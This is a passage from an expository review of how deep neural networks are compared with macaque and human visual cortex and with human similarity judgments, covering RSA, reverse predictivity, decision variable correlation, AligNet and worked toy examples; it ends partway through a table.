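*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) argued that networks were becoming worse models of inferotemporal cortex (IT) as engineers improved their performance. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) extended the argument to models of biology more generally.

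These claims can be reconciled with the steady gains from size in DINOv3. Raugel and colleagues kept the training procedure constant while they changed the size. A ranking of networks by accuracy compares many designs and procedures, some of which may improve accuracy while making a network less like the brain. The gains for DINOv3 were also small and concentrated in regions beyond the ventral stream, so a bigger network can predict the brain as a whole slightly better without being a better model of IT.

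Results from Benjamin Cowley and colleagues suggest that networks reached the plateau before they had explained nearly everything that could be explained in the recordings, at least for the visual cortex of macaques. Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System* reports that the team trained networks directly on cells' responses to carefully chosen natural images. These networks outperformed competing models by more than 30%, so the responses contained a good deal of predictable structure that the other models had missed.

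Cowley and colleagues then compressed their model to about a thousandth of its original size. They could trace how cells in the compact model combined simple features, such as edges and colours, to produce particular preferences, including those of a group of V4 cells that respond strongly to dots. The useful information in a very large network may therefore fit into a much smaller one. A model fitted directly to recordings can show what the cells compute but, unlike a network trained on photographs, it cannot show whether learning to recognise objects is enough to produce the same computation.

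### Moving pictures and the later response

Most of this evidence comes from still pictures, and the macaque studies often use only the average response over a tenth of a second. According to Kar (2019), the best predictors of individual IT cells' responses at the time were convolutional networks trained to categorise objects. In these networks, activity passes almost entirely in one direction, from input to output. The ventral stream also has many recurrent connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or between cells in the same area. These connections allow the brain to keep processing an image after the first wave of activity has reached IT.

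Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, in *Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex*, showed two macaques 200 half-second videos of objects moving across fixed backgrounds and recorded from 132 sites in IT. Networks that process each frame separately explained about 51% of the variance in the responses between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the video began, and about 19% between 470 and 570 milliseconds. Researchers often use the early interval for still pictures, but a study that records only that interval would miss most of this difference.

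One possible explanation is that the networks could not combine information from different frames. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this by comparing ordinary image networks with recurrent networks and networks designed for video. The video networks predicted IT modestly better, particularly later in the response.

To examine what the video networks had captured, the study then fitted readouts to activity produced by natural videos and tested them on altered versions that kept the motion but removed the objects' shapes and textures. The readouts from IT still worked, but those from every kind of network failed. The networks' information about motion seems to have been tied to the appearance of the moving objects, while IT also carried motion information that did not depend on appearance.

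*Investigating temporal integration in primate visual cortex using naturalistic video stimuli* reports 30 hours of recordings from macaque IT during 960 three-second clips of everyday objects and actions. The animals saw the clips forwards, backwards or as a single still frame. All the models the researchers tested fell well short of the noise ceiling on these longer videos too.

Training networks on video may still bring them closer to visual cortex. *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways* compared 1,280 networks with recordings made while the subjects viewed shapes defined by motion. The recordings came from three parts of IT and two areas of the dorsal pathway, which runs through the upper part of the brain. Video networks trained to predict what comes next best matched both pathways. The networks differed visibly in how well they matched the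 recordings, whereas the nine designs that Storrs and colleagues tested on still pictures had matched IT about equally well after fitting.

For still, natural images, the recordings therefore support the claim that networks trained on many photographs share a large part of the predictable variation in IT's responses, and that older models of vision share much less. Storrs and colleagues think their nine networks' shared design, a deep series of filters that each cover a small part of the picture, matters more than the differences between them. The success of DINOv3, which combines information across the picture in another way, suggests that even this description may be too narrow. A high score on such images is good evidence that a network belongs to a broad family of useful models, but does little to distinguish it from the others in that family.

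## What can a high match score leave undetected?

A match score reduces the comparison of two systems to one number, and systems that differ in important ways can receive the same score. How much this matters depends on the differences, and researchers have devised tests for several of them.

### Different features that produce the same distances

RSA compares the distances between images without recording which features produced those distances. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of glossy balloons, light bulbs and dogs. A system that responds only to shininess will place the balloons close to the light bulbs and far from the dogs, and so will a system that responds only to overall shape, since balloons and light bulbs are both rounded. RSA then gives the two systems a high score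 although they respond to different features. The researchers call this a mimic effect.

Their simplest demonstration describes each image with two numbers. One system's similarities depend on the straight-line distance between images, and the other's depend only on the angle between them, measured from (0, 0). Pictures of birds cluster around (1, 8) and pictures of bicycles around (8, 1). The centres of these clusters are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so both systems separate birds from bicycles and their tables of similarities correlate strongly. Pictures of dogs cluster around (1, 1) and pictures of aeroplanes around (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but they lie in the same direction, so the second system can't separate them and the correlation is low, even though neither system has changed.

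The researchers then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one network on ordinary small photographs from ten categories, and another on the same photographs with one pixel added, whose position revealed the category. They chose the positions so that categories far apart in the first network's representation had pixels far apart in the picture. The second network labelled images perfectly with the pixel and close to chance without it. Even so, on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the first network was close to the score between two normally trained networks.

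The same method worked with recordings from macaque IT, which covered 3,200 pictures in eight categories. This time, a white patch five pixels wide indicated the category. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched IT as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the same pictures, provided that categories closer together in IT also had patches closer together. Other arrangements of the patches produced much lower scores.

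A feature can line up with IT even if it was not chosen to fit brain data. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things near one another, inanimate things elsewhere, and faces grouped together. On human data that Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had also used, networks trained on these pixels matched IT as well as a normally trained network did. Many real features follow the same hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used any one of these could produce much the same distances.

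The monkeys and the people never saw the added pixels or patches, however. In the monkey experiment, the patch networks scored poorly on the original pictures, so an ordinary RSA test would have caught them. These experiments show that mimicry can happen and that common collections of pictures make it plausible. As Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments do not show that mimicry explains any published score. The usual safeguard, testing on held-out images, would help little if the misleading feature occurred naturally, because the held-out images would contain it too. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on more varied collections and running experiments that change one feature at a time.

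Another reply, a philosophical one, is that a representation is nothing more than a pattern of similarities. On this view, two systems with the same distances represent the pictures alike, whatever features they use, and the mimic effect would reveal a real similarity. But the birds and aeroplanes are still a problem for this view, since two systems could then have the same representation of one set of pictures and quite different representations of the next. The view also doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether the visual system identifies objects by shape or by shine.

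### Prediction in one direction

Encoding models have a different limitation, because they can ignore network features that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has one unit that follows an object's shape and another that follows the fine grain of the picture, while a site in IT follows only shape. The usual score measures only how well the units predict the site, which they do perfectly. It doesn't test the reverse, where the site predicts the shape unit perfectly but the grain unit not at all.

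In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) measured both directions with recordings from macaque IT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 natural or realistic images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against indoor or outdoor backgrounds, and 300 outlines, drawings and other stylised versions of the same objects.

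Networks with high scores in the usual direction, predicting responses in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) from network units, explained about 50% of the variance in IT. But many of their units could not be predicted from the IT recordings. Between monkeys, prediction worked about equally well in both directions, so Muzellec and Kar concluded that the asymmetry reflects a real mismatch between networks and brains.

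Electrodes reach so little of IT that the recorded sites might fail to predict a network unit simply because the relevant cells lie elsewhere. If that were the whole explanation, one monkey's sites should also be poor at predicting the other's, but according to York University's account, they didn't fail in the same way. This comparison between monkeys makes undersampling a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since the electrodes in every animal could have missed the same kinds of cell. The safest conclusion is that weighted sums of these recordings can't reproduce much of what the networks compute.

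Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts "common" and the others "unique". The common units were more relevant to behaviour. *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, a related conference abstract (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), reports that the best-predicted units accounted better than the worst-predicted ones for how well people and macaques told objects apart, across object categories. IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well also predicted human behaviour better, so the common units seem to capture something that different primates share.

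The size of the asymmetry depended on the network's number of features, its training objective and its robustness to adversarial perturbations. A network could therefore improve on this test by losing features that the brain lacks, without predicting the brain any better. The unique units also matter for labels, because the network's later layers can use them. A classifier can match IT well in the usual direction and still base some of its decisions on features that no one has found in IT.

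Regression can also make a network seem to contain brain-like parts that it lacks. Human visual cortex has areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places, and encoding models predict these areas well. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (2026) found that network units favouring the same categories lack the stable response profiles of the human areas. The study also fitted encoding models without any of these units, and others with only these units, and found that the units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding areas. A good prediction of the brain's face area is thus poor evidence that the network has a face area, because the regression may combine units that individually respond very differently from the brain area.

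### Agreement about the decision

Much of a representation may have no bearing on a particular decision. To tell a car from a chair, neither a monkey nor a network needs to encode the colour of the background, yet background colour could raise or lower their RSA score. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, therefore compare only the part of each representation that separates two categories. Their method works as follows, where an "observer" is either a monkey or a network:

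1. Take two categories, such as cars and chairs, and collect each observer's responses to every picture of them.
2. Reduce each observer's responses to 25 combined features, because the next step becomes unstable with thousands of features and few pictures.
3. Find the direction in this reduced space that best separates the cars from the chairs.
4. Note where each picture falls along that direction. This position is the picture's decision variable. A picture far to one side is clearly a car, and one near the middle could go either way.
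5. Correlate the two observers' decision variables across the pictures of one category, then repeat for every category in every pair and take the average.

The correlation must be computed within one category at a time, because any two competent observers put most cars on the car side, and a correlation across both categories would be high for nearly every such pair. Among cars alone, the correlation is high only if the cars closest to the chair side for one observer are also closest for the other. Two observers can both be right 90% of the time and still have a decision variable correlation of zero.

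Noise lowers the correlation, so Qian and colleagues correct it for reliability, much as Brain-Score does. They estimate each observer's reliability by splitting its neurons or units into two halves, rather than splitting the repeated showings, and correlating the decision variables from the two halves.

The researchers applied this to recordings of 100 V4 and IT neurons in each of two macaques that viewed the same 3,200 pictures. They compared the monkeys with standard ImageNet-trained networks, robust networks (which had extra training on adversarially perturbed images), and networks trained on much larger datasets.

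| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger collections, with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

Every kind of network agreed with the monkeys at most about half as well as the monkeys agreed with each other. Adversarial training made the robust networks closely resemble one another, but it did not make them more like the monkeys. Among the standard networks, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to agree less with the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and agreement. The correlation was −0.84 in recordings from a monkey in a separate experiment.

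Even the 0.29 may overstate how well networks match monkeys. Qian and colleagues also treated the raw pixels as an observer and got correlations of 0.15 and 0.20 with the two monkeys. The silhouettes of cars and chairs were visible in the direction in pixel space that best separated the two. Some of the agreement between networks and monkeys could therefore come from simple properties of these rather artificial pictures, the kind of confound that Dujmović and colleagues warned about.

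The study always used the last layer before the scores, and Storrs and colleagues found that the match to IT usually falls sharply towards the output. An earlier layer might therefore agree somewhat better with the monkeys, and the apparent drop in agreement among more accurate networks might shrink. The monkeys also looked at the pictures passively, so their "decisions" come from a readout that the researchers fitted. It is unknown whether the animals would have hesitated over the same cars.

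The results also conflict with an older line of evidence, in which networks trained on larger collections made more human-like mistakes. That work used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce. Qian and colleagues show that if the observers' accuracies differ by *d*, kappa can be no higher than

(1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²)

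When two observers' accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, kappa can't exceed 0.45, however similar their strategies are. A network can therefore gain a higher kappa with people just by getting better at distorted pictures, which people find easy. Decision variable correlation largely avoids this problem. On the pictures shown to the monkeys, RSA applied to category averages also showed agreement falling as ImageNet accuracy rose, so the decline doesn't seem to be an artifact of decision variable correlation.

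### Which parts of the response are recovered

A model can also predict the brain's response accurately on average and still miss some of the patterns that pictures produce across the voxels of a visual area. Accuracy is an average over voxels, so better predictions of other patterns can offset the ones the model misses.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, looked for these gaps in fMRI from eight people who each saw the same 515 natural images several times. They split each person's repeated responses into two halves and used each half to predict the other, to find which directions in the voxel space carry a reproducible signal. Only a few did, and the three most reproducible directions carried 89% of the total weight on average.

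The researchers then predicted the same person's responses from another person's brain or from a network. They calculated how much of each reproducible direction lies within the set of patterns that the prediction can produce. This coverage is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the set, so it is 1 if the direction lies entirely within the set, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0 at right angles. Predictions from another person's brain covered 0.96 of the leading direction and a weighted average of 0.87 over the first ten.

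The most informative comparison involved 29 pairs of networks. Each pair had a trained and an untrained network of the same design, and their prediction accuracies, the usual measure, differed by no more than 0.01. Coverage was higher in the trained networks by an average of 0.15, whereas it differed by less than 0.035 in 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains. In 21 of the 29 pairs, the trained network led by more than 0.035, and in two the untrained network did.

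This is good evidence that equal accuracy can hide a real difference, which in this case favours the trained networks. The study covered only V1 to V4, though, and Nakamura and colleagues caution that the method would need checking again in higher areas such as IT. A prediction can also have high coverage while producing patterns for the wrong images, so researchers need to report coverage alongside accuracy. Nobody yet knows what the individual directions represent.

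### What a good prediction can establish

Each of these tests finds a particular difference behind a high score. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, raised a more general objection by writing out in formal logic how people reason from a high score to the conclusion that a network works as the brain does. Roughly, the argument is that if a network works as the brain does, its activity will predict brain activity; its activity does predict brain activity; so it works as the brain does. This is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, because a network that works differently could also predict brain activity. A tide table, for example, predicts the height of the water at a pier without working like the sea.

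A high match score does not prove that a network works like the brain, but that objection would also count against most of science, where successful predictions support a theory without proving it. How much they support it depends on how likely the success would be if the theory were false. Suppose that 90% of networks that work like the brain would get a high score, and so would 60% of those that work differently. For someone who started at 50%, a high score would raise the probability that the network works like the brain to 60%. If only 10% of the different networks could get such a score, the same result would raise it to 90%.

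I think this is the best reading of the objection, and ordinary match scores look closer to the first case. After fitting, the nine designs that Storrs and colleagues tested matched human IT about equally well, though they can't all work in exactly the same way. The tests above are meant to lower the second percentage by finding conditions that a network is unlikely to meet unless it works more like the brain.

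In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023), Bowers and colleagues objected that benchmarks score networks on how well they predict responses to photographs in which many features vary together, so a high score doesn't show which features produced it. Psychologists usually test a hypothesis by changing one thing at a time, and Bowers and colleagues argued that deep networks account for almost no results from such experiments. They wanted modellers to explain these results instead of competing for the best predictions.

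Golan and colleagues (2023) responded that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, rather than a single hypothesis. When a particular network fails an experiment, the failure counts against that combination of design, training task and training images, and researchers can then build another. This seems a fair description of how the field makes progress, but it also means that no result can support "deep networks" in general as a model of vision. A high score can only support a specific network over specific rivals, and the rivals' scores are often too close to tell them apart. According to York University's account, Kar similarly wants networks to serve as hypotheses about the brain, and thinks they are poor ones if they can't be predicted from the brain in return.

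Another reply is to change the rules of comparison. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* limits the mapping to the kind that works between animals and applies it in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network. A network passes if it could take the place of a typical animal in the comparison. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* also requires the network to match behaviour. These standards would catch a network with many features that the brain lacks. They would help less with the mimic effect, because a network that tracked shine could still pass for an animal that tracked shape if shine and shape always varied together in the test pictures.

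*Do deep neural networks have brain like representations*, a 2024 review on the forum LessWrong, found only weak evidence that networks and brains converge on the same representations. It allowed that both may encode features in loosely similar ways, as directions in a space of activity.

*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) adds support for the idea of convergence. It compared 162 networks and found dimensions that recur across different designs, training tasks and image collections. Networks with more of these shared dimensions predicted macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74. The shared dimensions plausibly reflect the structure of the visual world, which shapes both brains and networks. That would also fit Muzellec and Kar's finding that only some of a network's units have a counterpart in IT. But the visual world includes the coincidences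 of shape, colour and texture that make the mimic effect possible, and networks trained on photographs could all have learned to rely on the same ones. Testing the networks on pictures in which these features don't occur together would show whether they have.

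## Do people and networks find the same images similar?

Brain recordings show how a visual system responds to pictures, but they don't establish which pictures a person would call alike. Researchers can ask people which pictures look similar, then compare the answers with the distances between a network's representations of the same pictures. How closely the two match depends on how researchers ask the question and whether they first adjust the network's distances to fit people's answers.

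### Asking people about similarity

The most direct method is to ask participants to rate how similar two pictures are on a numerical scale. But people may give different scores to the same degree of similarity, and they may have no precise sense of how similar two things are. The number of pairs also grows quickly, with 92 pictures already making 4,186 pairs.

In the arrangement task, a participant drags pictures around a screen and puts similar ones close together, so one trial gives a distance for every pair shown. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, used arrangements by 16 people, who each spent an hour on 92 pictures of people, animals, natural objects and artefacts. The first trial showed all 92 pictures. A program then chose smaller sets, averaging about 16 pictures, to collect more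 evidence on the pairs whose distances were least certain. The instructions deliberately left open what "similar" meant. Fifteen of the 16 people said afterwards that they had sorted the pictures by category, and most had used shape and colour within a category.

When people judge how similar two pictures are, they seem to rely on what the pictures mean at least as much as on how they look. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs of scenes by similarity and, in a separate session, 100 sentences describing those scenes. The average distances between photographs correlated at 0.78 with those between sentences. For individuals, the correlation between the two tasks was only 0.16, so the close match holds only for the group average. The two sets of judgments also overlapped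 in the first session, when each participant had seen only one kind of material, so the match did not depend on people remembering the photographs. Because people can make much the same judgments from a description, similarity judgments are a demanding test for a network that has only learned to name pictures.

The largest collection of similarity judgments comes from the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others, without using a numerical scale. Martin Hebart and colleagues used photographs of 1,854 everyday objects from a collection called THINGS, and their public dataset has grown to about 4.7 million answers from more than 12,000 people. The answers cover fewer than one in 200 of the roughly 1.06 billion possible triplets.

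Random guessing matches a person's choice a third of the time. The noise ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach, depends on how much people disagree. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out, but a knife, a table and a candelabra can divide people. If 15 of 25 people choose the table, a model that always gives the most popular answer is right only 60% of the time. Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 random triplets and estimated the ceiling at 67.2%. An accuracy of 61% is therefore about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

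To get an answer from a network, researchers calculate the similarity of each pair of pictures, keep the most similar pair and take the remaining picture as the odd one out. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two representations:

similarity(*i*, *j*) = *φ(i)* · *φ(j)* / (‖*φ(i)*‖ ‖*φ(j)*‖)

### Networks against lists of category names

Jozwik and colleagues compared their 92-picture arrangements with each layer of AlexNet and of VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014. They also built models from words describing the pictures. Fifteen people listed visible features, such as "eye" or "red", and categories, such as "face" or "animal". Another 14 marked which words applied to which pictures. For each word, two pictures counted as different if it applied to only one of them. After the researchers merged words that nearly always applied to the same pictures, 120 features and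 114 categories remained.

They then weighted the words, or the networks' features, to fit people's distances and used RSA to test the fit on held-out pictures. The last layer of each network matched people best, and AlexNet's last layer outperformed every model built from visible features. But the category words outperformed every layer of both networks, and adding a network layer to them did not improve the fit. Only very specific names, such as "great dane", did badly, probably because each applied to so few pictures that its weight did little to predict distances for new ones.

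People had to look at the pictures and supply the words for the category model, so it isn't a rival theory of vision. Its success is also unsurprising, because people sorted the pictures by category. It is more informative that networks trained only to name categories did worse. They were trained on 1,000 narrow categories, whereas people's arrangements formed a few broad groups: humans, other animals, natural objects and artefacts. VGG-16 also matched people no better than AlexNet did, despite having about half its error rate on ImageNet (7.4% against 15.4%, counting the top five labels).

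### The similarity a network has by itself

Jozwik and colleagues compared only two networks, so they could not tell which differences in training or design mattered. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared a much wider range of networks on the THINGS triplets and on two sets of arrangements. It first used the networks' similarities without fitting them to human judgments.

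Accuracy on ImageNet barely predicted agreement with people on the triplets, with a correlation of 0.10. To separate the possible causes, the researchers compared networks that differed in only one respect:

- Networks of the same design differed substantially in their agreement with people when they had different training objectives. An objective is the quantity that training tries to improve, such as the probability of the correct label.
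- Networks of different designs agreed with people about equally well when they had the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracy varied widely.
- The number of weights made no visible difference.

Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to represent two versions of a picture similarly and different pictures differently agreed with people better than those that learned only to represent the versions similarly, but they did worse on ImageNet. Simkova and colleagues later found that the training objective also mattered in two networks with the same design and training images. One learned to name categories, and the other learned to reproduce a language model's numerical encoding of each picture's caption. People's arrangements of both photographs and sentences matched the second network more closely.

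The training images also affected how well networks matched people's similarity judgments. Networks trained on ecoset, a collection of everyday categories, matched them less well than networks trained on ImageNet, even though ecoset had produced better models of higher visual cortex. A better model of cortex is therefore not always a better model of what people call similar. Networks trained on pictures with text, or on much larger and more varied collections, generally did better, but this advantage was inconsistent until the researchers adjusted the similarities.

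These comparisons used layers at or near the output, because earlier layers did worse. This may not hold for every kind of picture. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that the final layer of convolutional networks always matched people best, but that the middle layers matched best in vision transformers trained on pictures with text.

### What a linear transformation adds

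The 2022 study then allowed each network a linear transformation, a table of weights *W* that can stretch, shrink and mix the features of its final representation. The similarity of two pictures becomes

*S(i, j)* = (*Wφ(i)*) · (*Wφ(j)*)

A softmax turns the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. If the similarities are 2.0 for a retriever and a wolf, 1.0 for the wolf and a bus, and 0.5 for the retriever and the bus, the bus has a 63% probability of being the odd one out. The fitting procedure adjusts *W* to make people's choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. The researchers tested the result on triplets made only of pictures they had left out of the fit.

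The transformation raised agreement substantially. It also raised agreement with the two sets of arrangements, which came from a different task with different people and pictures, so the gain did not come only from memorising answers to particular triplets. The networks seem to have already contained many of the features that people use but weighted them differently, much as Storrs and colleagues concluded from brain scans.

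After the transformation, networks trained with text or on very large collections consistently scored higher than the others. But they all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the image-and-text collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures. A statistical model fitted only to the human choices, without the pictures, reached about 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that still larger collections were unlikely to close the gap and that networks might need another kind of supervision. They also found that the networks represented animals and food well but did worse with sport and royalty.

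### Training networks on human similarity

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried supplying such supervision. They call the method AligNet, and they had released a first version in 2024. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so they used a few million to generate many more artificial ones:

1. They fitted a linear transformation to a large vision network, using the THINGS answers. The targets were estimated probabilities for all three choices, so the fit also captured how unsure people were. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7% of triplets.
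2. They sorted the 1.28 million ImageNet pictures into 500 clusters according to the teacher's similarities, and made 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher assigned probabilities to the three possible choices in every triplet.
4. They continued training other networks, the "students", until their probabilities came close to the teacher's.

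The last step minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the teacher's probability for a choice and *q* is the student's. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The training changes the network that produces the representations, whereas the 2022 transformation acted on finished representations.

The team collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments, called Levels, to find out where the original networks went wrong. Some triplets had pictures from three broadly different categories, some had pictures from only one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another.

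| Triplet | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 46–58%, one at 63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original networks did well when the task resembled classification, as in the bottom row. With three broadly different categories, one standard image classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background. After training with AligNet, the same network placed lizards close to other animals and scored 66%. As with AlexNet, the likely cause of the original errors is that the training labels don't indicate which categories belong together.

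Some scores exceed the agreement between people because the team scored networks against the majority's answer. A network that always matched the majority would beat most individuals, who sometimes disagree with it. The students' uncertainty also more closely matched people's. On the broad triplets, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

AligNet also improved agreement with ratings and arrangements not used in its training, so the students probably hadn't learned only the quirks of one task. Two general-purpose text-and-image models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, roughly matched or slightly beat the better original vision networks on Levels, but scored well below the AligNet versions. For those two models at least, large-scale language training had not by itself produced human-like similarity judgments.

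With the new similarities, the students classified new pictures better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset when given a single labelled example of each category. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to mislabel, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These photographs contain no adversarial perturbations, so the gain is not evidence of resistance to them.

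AligNet shows that researchers can train a network to rate the similarity of images much as people do, and that this is useful. It doesn't show that networks come to do this by learning to recognise objects, and the original scores suggest that many do so only partly. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, because human judgments contain contradictions and vary between individuals and cultures.

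### The dimensions behind a choice

Two systems can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) looked for these reasons in people and in the network VGG-16. They derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from the network's last layer before the scores, without fitting the network to human data, and applied the same statistical method to these choices and to people's. The method describes each picture with a small number of dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "round", whose values can't be negative, so one dimension can't cancel another.

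People's choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's yielded 70. The two resulting tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual, semantic (concerned with meaning), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions clearly dominated among those from people, while the network had a larger share of visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from pictures with text.

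Even dimensions that looked alike often differed in detail. The animal dimension for people had high values for animals in general. Its closest counterpart in VGG-16 had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. To find which dimensions mattered most to each choice, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and recalculated the choice's probability. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice, but different dimensions mattered most for people than for the network.

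This doesn't necessarily make VGG-16 a poor model of human vision. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may also rely mainly on visual features when they recognise an object at a glance, and use what they know about it only when asked what it resembles.

### Can the best fit identify the right network?

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the highest-scoring network is the best model of human similarity when several fitted networks predict people's choices almost equally well. They used artificial data, for which they knew the right answer.

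One study fitted a linear transformation for each of 20 networks to about 4.5 million human answers from the THINGS dataset, then adjusted the randomness of each network's choices to match how much people disagreed. It used each network in turn to generate artificial answers, refitted all 20 to those answers, and compared how well they predicted them. The test succeeded if the network that had generated the answers predicted them best.

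With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the network that had generated the data ranked first less than 20% of the time, where chance would be 5%. With 100,000 triplets it ranked first less than half the time, and with 4.2 million less than 80% of the time. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The errors were also systematic, because one version of CLIP often ranked first on data that other networks had generated.

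The transformation caused much of the problem. Networks whose distances had to change a lot to fit the human answers were harder to identify afterwards, because fitting moved them all towards the same human pattern. More restricted transformations made the generating network easier to identify but predicted the human answers less accurately.

This weakens some conclusions from the 2022 study more than others. Networks with the same objective but different designs agreed with people about equally well in the raw similarities too, so fitting can't fully explain that result. Networks trained with text or on very large collections led consistently only after fitting. When Avitan and Golan checked only whether the top-scoring network had the same type of objective as the network that generated the data, it did in just 74% of cases, even with 4.2 million triplets. This problem is less likely to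 affect AligNet's gains, because they come from comparing each network with its earlier version on new human judgments.

Avitan and Golan caution that their percentages depend on the 20 networks they chose and that the results may not apply to brain recordings. Real comparisons with people are harder in one respect, because human vision is not among the candidates, so even the best-fitting network is only the least wrong of them. Avitan and Golan recommend using pictures on which the networks disagree, because almost any reasonable model would get many random triplets right.

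## How can two systems agree on similarity and still label differently?

A network whose distances between images matched people's similarity judgments exactly could still label those images differently than people do. Similarity is a relation between two images, but a label depends on which side of a decision boundary an image falls, and many different boundaries can divide the same set of images.

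### One set of distances, many boundaries

Suppose two systems represent four drinking vessels by the same two numbers, width and handle size, each measured from the average. One system calls a vessel a "mug" if it is wider than average, while the other does so if its handle is larger than average.

| Vessel | Width | Handle | Label by width | Label by handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | mug | mug |
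| B | 10 | −1 | mug | cup |
| C | −10 | 1 | cup | mug |
| D | −10 | −1 | cup | cup |

The representations are identical, so the distances are too. RSA, CKA, encoding models and even one-to-one matching of units would all give a perfect score. Yet the systems agree only about A and D. Swapping "mug" and "cup" in one system doesn't help, because they would then agree only about B and C. The systems differ only in the readout, which puts all its weight on width in one and on the handle in the other.

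The distances do tell us something about labels. If two systems have the same distances between a set of images, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift will bring one set of points exactly onto the other. Any division that a linear readout can make in one system is then available in the other as well. Distances also limit how much two scores can differ. For a readout with weights *w*,

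|*w* · *φ(x)* − *w* · *φ(y)*| ≤ ‖*w*‖ ‖*φ(x)* − *φ(y)*‖

so two images that lie close together get similar scores unless the weights are large. But similar scores can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. A and B are only 2 units apart, and the system that goes by handles gives them different names.

A linear readout can label the same representation in many ways. There are 16 ways to give each of the four vessels one of two names, and a single straight boundary can produce 14 of them. The other two group A with D and B with C, which a straight boundary can't do because each pair sits at opposite corners of a rectangle. When a system has more units than there are images, a linear readout can usually produce every possible labelling. A readout from the 4,096 units of AlexNet's last representation could give any names to the 92 pictures that Jozwik and colleagues used, unless the response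 to one picture was a weighted sum of the responses to the others.

In practice, training restricted AlexNet's readout much more tightly than this. But the restriction came largely from labels people supplied, which a table of distances between 92 pictures doesn't contain.

### How a near-perfect score can miss the feature that matters

Real comparisons don't produce identical distances, and even a very small mismatch can matter. Suppose another system represents the same vessels but swaps the handle values of the two wide ones, so that A is at (10, −1) and B is at (10, 1). C and D stay where they were.

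| Pair | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 4 |
| C and D | 4 | 4 |
| A and C | 400 | 404 |
| B and D | 400 | 404 |
| A and D | 404 | 400 |
| B and C | 404 | 400 |

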